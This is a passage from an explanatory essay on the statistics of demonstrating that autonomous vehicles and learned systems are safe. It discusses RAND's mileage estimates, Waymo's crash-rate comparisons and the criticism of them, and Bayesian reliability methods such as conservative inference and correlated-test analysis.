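In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, an American research organisation, applied these formulas to self-driving cars. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three different claims about each of those rates.

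| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three: 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million. It is a minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the numerator from 3.00 to 4.74 and the distance to about 435 million miles, and a second raises the distance to about 578 million. A lower confidence level reduces the distance required. Kalra and Paddock mention that car makers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

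Estimating the rate takes much longer because the precision depends directly on the number of failures, not the number of miles. After x failures, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.96 ÷ √x as a share of the estimate, so a margin of 20 per cent requires 96 failures. A fleet with the same fatality rate as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, and be involved in about 96 deaths, before its rate could be estimated this precisely.

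The last row is for a fleet of driverless cars that kills 20 per cent fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock calculate that after 5 billion miles, the fleet would have a 50 per cent chance of a record good enough to show that it was better than human drivers. They call this chance the power of the test. Raising it to 80 per cent takes 11 billion miles, over which the driverless cars would kill about 99 people and human drivers about 124. The distance rises steeply for smaller improvements, reaching 215 billion miles for a 5 per cent reduction.

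Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, since they depend on the human rate being exactly known and fixed. The death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, and people do not report every injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and more than 500 years to cover the 11 billion.

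### Rates that no fleet can measure

Aviation engineers had faced the same problem with much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because the testing would take too long. Flight-critical systems have to meet a limit of roughly one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand computers running in parallel.

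Engineers had hoped to avoid this much testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates. To check it, a tester would have to count how often both versions fail together, and those joint failures are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults, did not reduce the testing to a practical amount.

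Their argument still holds because it depends on how long a rare event takes to appear, not on the kind of software. Driving is different only because road deaths are much more frequent than one in a billion hours. At 25 miles per hour, the rate for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's report is about one death in 3.7 million hours, some 270 times as frequent. That is still rare, but a large enough fleet can drive enough hours to measure it.

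### What driverless fleets have established

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has such a fleet. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It drove 50.7 million of those miles in the last three months of that period, and at that pace it would have passed RAND's 275 million in early July. By late October, Alphabet's chief executive had put the total above 300 million, according to a Chinese news brief, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla's customers had driven more than 8 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving software by February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*. But that software assists a human driver, so its record measures the software and the supervising human together.

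Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving could show that a car was safe before the public used it. Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying the public, so its record wasn't available when the company decided to release the cars. The record can still support or undermine that decision in retrospect.

Waymo takes data on its own cars' crashes from the reports that American regulators require from every operator of automated vehicles. For comparison, it calculates a human crash rate from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It weights this rate by location, so that districts where its cars drive more count for more, and then multiplies the result by its cars' mileage to get the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

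A fleet's crash rate and the national rate it is compared with have to be measured in the same unit. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve 1.8 vehicles on average, and Waymo gives the national rates for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company fleet records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so its rate corresponds to the rate of crashed vehicles. Comparing it with the rate of crashes would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

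The next table shows the results to June 2026. The expected and actual numbers in the first two rows are calculated from the reductions Waymo reports, and those in the other rows are Waymo's own counts. The intervals come from the Poisson method, with 2.5 per cent left out at each end, and assume that the human rate is known exactly.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
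|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| … between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| … with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| … with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| … with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| … front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Waymo's published intervals also allow for chance variation in the human figures, but this makes very little difference. In an example with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, Waymo shows that the interval hardly changes once the human record exceeds 100 million miles, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the count of 34. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on how many crashes the smaller fleet has had and how far its rate is from the human one. This answers a common complaint that the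 fleet's mileage is tiny beside the 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year.

The estimate has been stable as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), summarises Waymo's earlier papers. In the first of them, Kusano and colleagues found an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The figure is now 82 per cent over 271.3 million miles, 38 times the distance. A 2025 paper by Kusano's team covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Both of the Kusano papers went through peer review. The update to 271.3 million miles uses the same methods but has not been reviewed separately.

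Rear-end crashes are Waymo's weakest result, and the crash reports suggest why. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in Understanding AI, reviews the reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light. A stopped car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo's comparison ignores fault, so such crashes count fully against it, just as they count against human drivers who are hit while waiting at a light.

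The city results show that a record of zero crashes is weaker evidence when a fleet has driven less. Waymo had no crashes with serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and reports a 100 per cent reduction for each city. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance in Los Angeles, so the upper bound on Waymo's rate there is 3/10, or 30 per cent of the human rate. In Atlanta they would have had only about 1.9, so the bound is 3/1.9, or nearly 1.6 times the human rate. The Atlanta record alone therefore doesn't exclude a fleet that is considerably more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having no such crashes over that distance.

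### Disputes over the comparison

Critics question whether the average human driver is the right benchmark for Waymo's cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers that it wants to know how its cars affect the current crash rate, so the benchmark should include everyone on the road.

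A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo addresses the point about old cars more directly. It compared third-party liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with two human benchmarks, both given in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with all drivers, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with drivers of the newest vehicles, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so modern equipment explains very little of the difference.

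Nobody has an equivalent figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive, but a rough estimate is possible. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent, with some overlap. Suppose that half of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers would not happen if all the drivers were sober, alert and rested. That would leave 29, and Waymo's three would still be about 90 per cent fewer. A stricter benchmark therefore reduces Waymo's measured advantage, but it would have to be far stricter than this one to reverse the result.

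A second dispute concerns where and when the cars drive. The comparison needs the location weighting because the human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, which would make a national average badly misleading. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. None of the five areas gets much snow, so its record, like the imaginary detector's, has no data for that condition. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results apply only to those streets in that weather, and even there a good average may hide a bad result in one condition.

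Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, because a robotaxi between fares has nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo accepts this but points to crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. Airbags deploy whether or not the Waymo has passengers, and the reduction in these crashes is also 82 per cent, so empty cars can't explain much of the result.

Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, because police records also leave out untouched vehicles. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not supposed to use freeways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. Understanding AI reports that a driver steering around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. On this account nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count even if freeway crashes did. The same rule applies to human drivers, but if driverless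 cars stop in bad places more often than people do, it leaves out a kind of harm that is more typical of driverless cars.

Human drivers don't report every crash, whereas Waymo must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. To correct for this, Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. It divides the reported number by 0.68, which increases it by nearly half. Without the correction, the 1,024 expected crashes would be about 696, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo warns that the true share probably varies from place to place. It makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so any under-reporting of those would make human drivers look better than they are.

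Waymo's own count of serious-injury crashes may be too low. A crash enters the count only when a police report confirms the severity, and Waymo lists the severity as unknown if it can't obtain the report in time. The count includes only three confirmed crashes, so two more would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 per cent.

Waymo, which sells the rides, wrote most of these studies. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Infobae's article that summary dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases and minor incidents. Waymo replies that regulators can investigate its crash reports and that anyone can download its data and repeat the analysis.

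The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body run by American car insurers, has made its own comparison. It examined 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's, which is good evidence that Waymo's choices in the analysis did not produce the result, though outsiders still depend on the company for much of the information about its crashes and mileage. In Austin, the institute found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, for crashes of any severity. Its president, David Harkey, has also warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

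*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types, for every driverless operator that files federal reports, so it doesn't need mileage. If one type of crash falls by more than the total, its share of crashes shrinks. In Waymo's figures, intersection crashes make up 39 per cent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 8 per cent of Waymo's own. The comparison can confirm that intersection crashes fell by more than crashes as a whole, but it can't show that crashes became rarer overall, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

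### What the record shows about deaths

The reductions in injury crashes, airbag deployments, and the combined category of serious injuries and deaths are too large to be explained by chance or any of these objections, at least on city streets like those where Waymo operates. But Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

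Its other figures still show that the comparison includes at most three fatal crashes, because fatal crashes are part of a category that had three crashes in 271.3 million miles. The table below gives the upper bound for each possible number of fatal crashes, counting one death per crash.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
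| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

All four bounds are above the 1.09 in Kalra and Paddock's report, though the first is only slightly above it. At 300 million miles, a fleet with no fatal crash would have a bound of 1.00 and pass their easiest test, but a single fatal crash would raise the bound to 1.58 and the fleet would fail. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and because it counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts its own cars in fatal crashes. A proper test would use the rate at which human-driven cars are involved in fatal crashes on the same streets.

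The 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's last row assume an improvement of only 20 per cent, and a larger improvement would take fewer miles to demonstrate. Suppose that driverless cars have a fatality rate 80 per cent below the human rate, in line with the reduction in their injury crashes. Over 578 million miles, the expected number of deaths would be about 6.3 for human drivers and about 1.3 for the driverless fleet. Two deaths or fewer would show with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet had a lower fatality rate than human drivers, and the chance of that result would be 87 per cent. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. As with the billing conversations, the analyst would have to choose the distance in advance, because a company that repeats the test every quarter has several chances to pass.

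The mileage does not establish that deaths will fall as much as injuries. The reductions in injury crashes range from 48 per cent for rear-end crashes to 97 per cent for single-vehicle crashes, so the effect on deaths depends on which kinds of crash kill people. Waymo has tried to estimate this effect by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and putting its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces the cars, the road and the other driver's reactions, and they cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers had in one city.

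## Adding earlier evidence when failures are too rare to count

Waymo's fleet has driven far enough to show a reduction in injuries but not in deaths, and most AI systems have much shorter records. Their assessors often have other evidence, such as simulation results, an analysis of the safety mechanisms, or the history of similar systems. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such evidence with operating data. The assessor expresses the other evidence as a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate. The assessor then multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have produced the observed record, and rescales the results to add up to one.

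Adding earlier evidence as a prior changes what confidence means. Classical confidence describes the method of assessment, while Bayesian confidence is the assessor's own probability that the claim is true, given the prior and the operating record. This probability is closer to what most people want to know, but a bad prior will make it misleading.

### Starting from near ignorance

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an assessor with almost no earlier evidence. After t hours without a failure, this assessor should put the chance of another t hours without one at only about 50%.

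To see why, let r be the failure rate per hour and suppose that every value of r seemed equally plausible at the start. The chance of t failure-free hours at rate r is e^(−rt), so after the test the plausibility of each value is proportional to e^(−rt). Rescaling gives the distribution t × e^(−rt). The chance of a further s hours without failure is the average of e^(−rs) over this distribution:

∫ t × e^(−rt) × e^(−rs) dr = t ÷ (t + s)

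When s equals t, the result is one half. For a 95 per cent chance, t has to be 19 times s, so the assessor would need 19 years without a failure to be that confident of no failure in the next year.

In practice, operating data alone therefore cannot show that a system meets a very demanding limit. Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours gives about a 10 per cent chance of a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Those figures imply about 100 million flying hours. To be 90 per cent confident of no failure in those hours, an assessor who started from near ignorance would first need to see 900 million failure-free hours.

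Finding and fixing faults improves a program's reliability less and less as testing continues. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They explain that faults causing frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

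Priors meant to express little knowledge can also give different answers. A prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely gives almost exactly RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 176 million. The two would nearly agree after many failures. But Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and that an assessor who picks a convenient curve adds assumptions that no evidence supports.

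### Stating only what the assessor can defend

Conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind the results on untyped failures, doesn't require an assessor to choose a whole curve. Suppose a driverless farm vehicle must not have a collision on more than one mile in 1,000. Its developers aimed for one in 10,000, and an assessor who has examined the design is 90 per cent confident that they succeeded but can't defend any more detailed belief.

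Let x be the vehicle's true failure probability per mile, ε the developers' goal, θ the assessor's prior confidence that x is at most ε, and p the limit in the claim. The next step is to find the prior that is least favourable to the claim after n miles without a collision, among all priors that fit the assessor's one statement.

The prior must assign probability θ to values of x between zero and ε. The chance of n collision-free miles, (1 − x)^n, is smallest in that range when x = ε, so the record supports a good vehicle least if all of θ is placed there. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, must go above ε. Any of it placed between ε and p would count towards the claim, so the least favourable prior puts all of it just above p. A much worse vehicle would probably have had a collision by now, while one barely over the limit is hard to rule out.

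This leaves a prior with only two possible values, and Bayes' rule gives:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

After 1,000 miles, the first term is 0.9 × 0.9999^1000, or 0.814, and the second is 0.1 × 0.999^1000, or 0.037. The confidence is the first term divided by the sum of the two, 0.814 ÷ 0.851, or 95.7 per cent. The classical calculation gives 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. The table shows how much the confidence depends on θ.

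| Prior confidence in the goal | Confidence in the limit after 1,000 miles | Collision-free miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 830 |
| 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 21% | 5,710 |
| Classical calculation | 63% | 2,995 |

The gain comes from the assessor's starting odds. A thousand collision-free miles are 0.905 ÷ 0.368, or 2.46, times as likely from the good vehicle as from the bad one, so they multiply the assessor's odds that the vehicle is good by 2.46, whatever those odds were. Odds of 9 to 1 become 22 to 1, while even odds become only 2.46 to 1. An assessor who started more than 95 per cent confident that the vehicle was good would need no driving, and one who started below about 56 per cent would need more miles than the classical calculation requires.

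No amount of driving can support a limit stricter than ε, because the assessor's statement allows the vehicle to be exactly at ε. The assessor also has to find the least favourable prior again for each new claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior which is conservative for one claim may not be for another. For a limit of one collision in 100 miles, for example, the least favourable prior would place the bad vehicle just above 0.01. An assessor who reused that prior for the limit of one in 1,000 would be more than 99.99 per cent confident after 1,000 miles, instead of the correct 95.7 per cent, because so bad a vehicle would almost certainly have had a collision by then.

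### Road deaths and the effect of a single failure

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question of how far self-driving cars must travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. They assumed the developers were aiming for a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate. The next table gives the mileages they calculated for a record without deaths. The conservative figures for one death come from putting the same assumptions into their general formula.

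| Method | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 million | 435 million |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

If prior confidence is strong and no deaths occur, the method needs a quarter of RAND's distance. One death raises the requirement more than twentyfold, to well over three times the classical figure.

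This happens because a death changes which prior is least favourable. The chance of one death in n miles is proportional to x(1 − x)^(n − 1), which is tiny when x is tiny. The death therefore counts most heavily against the hypothesis that the car is good when a good car is assumed to be almost perfect, so the method moves the probability θ from ε down to the lowest value that the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death in a million billion miles, since even perfect software can't prevent every tyre failure. If the assessor could justify a floor a thousand times higher, the requirement after one death would fall from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million. With a floor of zero, one death would reduce confidence to zero, and no number of further miles could raise it.

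Zhao and colleagues' own example with one death uses a stricter limit, 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, and requires 3.88 billion miles. Without the death, about 190 million would be enough. In their example of a fleet with 43 deaths and a limit 20 per cent below the human rate, the conservative method requires 78.9 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion for a prior that treats all values as equally likely.

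Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, questions whether such a sensitive method is useful in practice. In one of his examples, two accidents in 500 miles reduce an assessor's confidence in a limit on the failure probability from 2.8 per cent to about one in 750,000. The drop is so large because the assessor has stated so little. Someone who says only that the failure probability is at most ε has not ruled out a nearly perfect system, and the method relies on that possibility to produce the low figure. A more informative prior would make the drop smaller, but the assessor would need evidence for it.

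Whether a large fleet has driven enough miles to satisfy an assessor may therefore depend on a single fatal crash. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are nearly four times the 69 million that an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence would need if the fleet had had no fatal crashes, but less than a fifth of what the same assessor would need if it had had one.

### What could justify the prior confidence

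Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating θ mainly from the fraction of earlier systems, built and checked in a similar way, that turned out to meet their goal. They would reduce that fraction somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. Simulated driving without failures could then raise the estimate.

For road deaths, this history is almost impossible to obtain. Even a single earlier fleet would need about 27.5 billion miles without a death for its record to show that it had met the goal in the example. The same rule gives 275 million miles for the human rate. Even with such records, a handful of earlier systems would not support a high θ. If nine out of ten had met their goals, the 95 per cent lower bound on the underlying success rate would be only about 61 per cent.

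Even for conventional software, engineers have collected little of this history. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that nobody records how often a formally proved property turns out to be false. They add that good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, not that it has a particular low failure rate. Such evidence is useful for a simple shutdown program, which could realistically be perfect, but much less useful for a learned pedestrian detector, which everyone expects to fail sometimes. The detector's assessor has to defend a belief about a failure rate above zero, and checks on the development process provide little direct support for that belief.

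Zhao and colleagues therefore look for most of the support outside the learned model. A car may have a separate safety system with a simple job, such as stopping the car, which engineers may be able to build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods. That is a reasonable source of prior confidence if the safety system can catch the learned model's mistakes. But if it relies on the learned detector to locate people, it may also miss a pedestrian the detector misses. Retraining the model can also change which mistakes reach the safety system, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Popov cites work suggesting that existing safety monitors are far from perfect.

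Simulation can supply far more exposure than road testing (Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020), but its results are relevant only if the simulated world resembles the real one. Littlewood and Strigini observe that as computers have made long tests practical, doubts have shifted from the number of tests to the equipment that runs them and the rules used to judge the results. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others attribute to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, because the strongest supportable claim depends on the system and the available evidence.

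A θ of 90 per cent for a learned model therefore needs its own justification. An assessor can at least show how much the result depends on θ by repeating the calculation with lower values. If the farm vehicle passes at 90 per cent but fails at 50, the decision depends more on the design review than on the 1,000 miles.

### When more success lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that each mile is an independent trial. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines the effect of an assessor having some doubt about that assumption. It adds a second unknown, λ, the probability that a failure follows immediately after another failure. The trials are independent if λ equals the ordinary failure probability x, while failures and successes both cluster if λ is larger.

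At the extreme, when λ equals 1, every trial has the same result as the first, which succeeds with probability 1 − x. A thousand successes are then no better evidence than one, because a system over the limit would be almost as likely to produce them as a good system.

Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, combined these doubts with the simple kind of prior that the farm vehicle's assessor used. Suppose that the assessor still has 90 per cent confidence in the goal but also sees a 5 per cent chance that successive miles are positively correlated. In the least favourable prior, that 5 per cent belongs to a vehicle just over the limit with λ equal to 1. The confidence after n miles becomes:

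0.9 × 0.9999^n ÷ [0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.05 × 0.999^n + 0.05 × 0.999]

The last term does not shrink as n grows, whereas the other two do. The table compares this with the calculation for independent miles.

| Miles without a collision | Confidence if miles are independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| 2,200 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 86.9% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 10.8% |

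With the doubt included, confidence peaks just under 93 per cent, so the vehicle can never pass a test that requires 95 per cent confidence by driving without a collision. After 50,000 miles, even a vehicle that exactly met its goal should have had about five collisions, and would have less than a 1 per cent chance of having had none. Salako and Zhao mention that a collision-free record may instead mean that the tests are easier than real driving, or that the procedure for detecting failures is missing them.

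The 2022 paper reports the same rise and fall with full priors, for assessors who allowed a 5 per cent chance of positive correlation and a 5 per cent chance of negative correlation. It proves that confidence must eventually fall to zero under those priors whenever the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation. Negative correlation made no visible difference. The results with and without the allowance for correlation stayed close for longer when the assessor began with more confidence in the limit.

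The fall in confidence depends on a pessimistic reading of θ, in which the good vehicle is no better than its goal. If the assessor could instead give 90 per cent probability to the vehicle never failing, confidence would level off at 94.7 per cent, because a vehicle that never fails would produce an endless run of successes. Salako and Zhao recommend this form of prior for simple nuclear protection software that may contain no faults, but they don't consider perfection plausible for the learned software in a self-driving car.

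They also found that a record with some failures can eventually give more confidence than a perfect one. A perfect record leaves open the possibility that every trial must have the same outcome, but a single failure among successes rules it out. The assessor's confidence can then approach certainty as successes accumulate, although each additional failure greatly increases the number of successes required, and consecutive failures increase it further.

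Long failure-free operation is not generally bad news. The calculation shows what an assessor cannot exclude, and more miles of the same kind will not exclude it. The money would be better spent checking whether the test routes resemble normal use and whether the failure detector works, for example by feeding it recordings of known collisions. Such evidence could justify reducing the 5 per cent.

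### When driving conditions change

Popov argues that methods that treat all miles alike, including the conservative one, can miss a change in risk when the mix of conditions changes. He proposes a multivariate model that has a separate prior for the accident probability in each condition and another for the proportion of miles in each, and updates them all with driving data.

His main example has five conditions. The assessor initially expects 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles in the hardest one, and expects it to account for 10 per cent of driving. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, including 127 miles in the hardest condition. The expected accident rate there falls to 4.7 per 1,000 miles, and the expected rates in the other four conditions fall slightly. But the expected share of driving in the hardest condition rises to 22.8 per cent.

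The second change outweighs the first, so the accident-free drive raises the overall expected accident rate. Multiplying each rate by its share and adding the results gives 2.29 accidents per 1,000 miles before the drive and 2.45 after it. A model with only one accident probability would have given a lower rate after the drive, because it can't account for where the miles were driven.

The figures are invented, Popov calls his examples contrived, and the accident rates are far higher than anyone would accept on public roads. The forecast worsened only because the drive suggested that the cars would spend more time in difficult conditions than the assessor first expected. With the original mix of conditions, the forecast would have improved to 1.95 accidents per 1,000 miles, so the drive gave no evidence that the cars themselves were worse than expected. The change to the mix is justified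 only if the 500 miles resemble future use. If the developers had sent the cars into difficult conditions on purpose, as they often do in testing, the assessor should update the accident rates but not the expected mix.

Popov also argues that conservative Bayesian inference can be too optimistic. For a limit of one accident per 1,000 miles, conservative inference keeps the assessor's confidence at its prior value of 2.83 per cent, while the multivariate model lowers it to 2.3 per cent. The criticism is fair because the method is conservative only among priors for a single failure probability.

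His larger gap, for a limit of three accidents per 1,000 miles, seems to come from a mistake. He reports 92.6 per cent for the conservative method and 76.3 per cent for the multivariate model. To get the first figure, he set θ to 82.1 per cent, the prior confidence in the limit of three per 1,000, instead of the prior confidence in the much stricter goal of one per 1,000. That confidence is only 2.83 per cent, and with it the formula gives about 7 per cent, which is far more cautious than the multivariate model's figure.

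### The case for simpler models

The multivariate model requires many more prior beliefs than the conservative method. Popov's example uses fifteen numbers: two for the prior in each of the five conditions, and five for the mix of conditions. The conservative method needs only a goal, the confidence in it, and a floor if there have been failures. When failures are rare, a more realistic model may simply add guesses, because the data will do little to correct a badly chosen number.

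Popov's model also assumes that experience in one condition gives no information about the others. This could be too pessimistic, since a fault in the braking software would probably appear in both rain and sunshine. A model with one failure probability makes the opposite assumption, that a mile in any condition is equally informative about all of them. Popov considers that extreme and hard to justify, but accepts that his own assumption may be hard to justify too. Statistical tools can describe partial dependence between conditions, but he leaves open how an assessor would choose the settings.

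Zhao and colleagues defend assuming a constant failure probability as a first approximation. The assumption allows a direct comparison with RAND's results, and it could be reasonable if a simple, unchanging safety system determines most of the car's overall risk. Popov himself accepts that an assessor may be justified in ignoring changes in the mix of conditions for a large fleet whose average use is stable. The fleet's overall failure rate then includes difficult conditions in the right proportion, even if no one has measured them separately.

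His criticism is strongest for a new system with a small fleet, whose early miles may come mostly from easy roads. An assessor can still use the simple model for claims about the roads already driven, but needs a failure rate for each condition to make claims about a different mix. The fleet may have driven only a few hundred miles in each of the difficult conditions.

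## Breaking performance down by condition and estimating what was never seen

Measuring each condition separately, as Popov recommends, requires a lot of data. Suppose the manufacturer of the pedestrian detector describes every encounter by six factors: light, weather, type of road, distance, clothing, and how much of the person is visible. If each factor has five levels, there are 5^6 = 15,625 conditions. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of people in one condition requires 299 encounters without a miss, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Doing the same for every condition requires 15,625 × 299 encounters, or about 4.7 million, divided equally among the conditions.

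Even then, the confidence applies to each condition separately. A detector that missed exactly 1 per cent of people everywhere would pass in about 770 conditions by luck. To be 95 per cent confident about all the conditions at once, the assessor can divide the 5 per cent chance of error among them, but this raises the requirement to 1,259 encounters per condition, or nearly 20 million in total.

In real use, encounters are also spread very unevenly across conditions. Suppose the factors vary independently, and each has one usual level that applies to 80 per cent of encounters and four unusual levels that apply to 5 per cent each. The table shows how 4.7 million ordinary encounters would then be distributed.

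| Unusual circumstances at once | Number of conditions | Share of encounters | Expected encounters in each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 1,225,000 |
| 1 | 24 | 39% | 76,500 |
| 2 | 240 | 25% | 4,780 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 8% | 299 |
| 4 | 3,840 | 1.5% | 19 |
| 5 | 6,144 | 0.15% | 1 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.006% | 0.07 |

The first three rows contain only 265 conditions but 90 per cent of encounters, and the manufacturer would have plenty of records for each condition. The last three rows contain 90 per cent of the conditions but less than 2 per cent of encounters. Collecting 299 encounters in one condition from the last row would take about 19 billion encounters overall.

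In practice the factors are related (fog is more common at dawn, for example), so some combinations are more frequent than the table suggests and others never occur. More driving of the same kind adds little data to the sparse rows. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) warns that a large test mileage can be deceptive because each further mile on a quiet, familiar highway adds less information than the one before.

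An assessor can, and often should, shorten the list by merging conditions that make little difference to performance. The colour of a coat, for example, may hardly matter in daylight. But a merged condition may contain a small group of demands on which the system does badly.

### Bad conditions inside good averages

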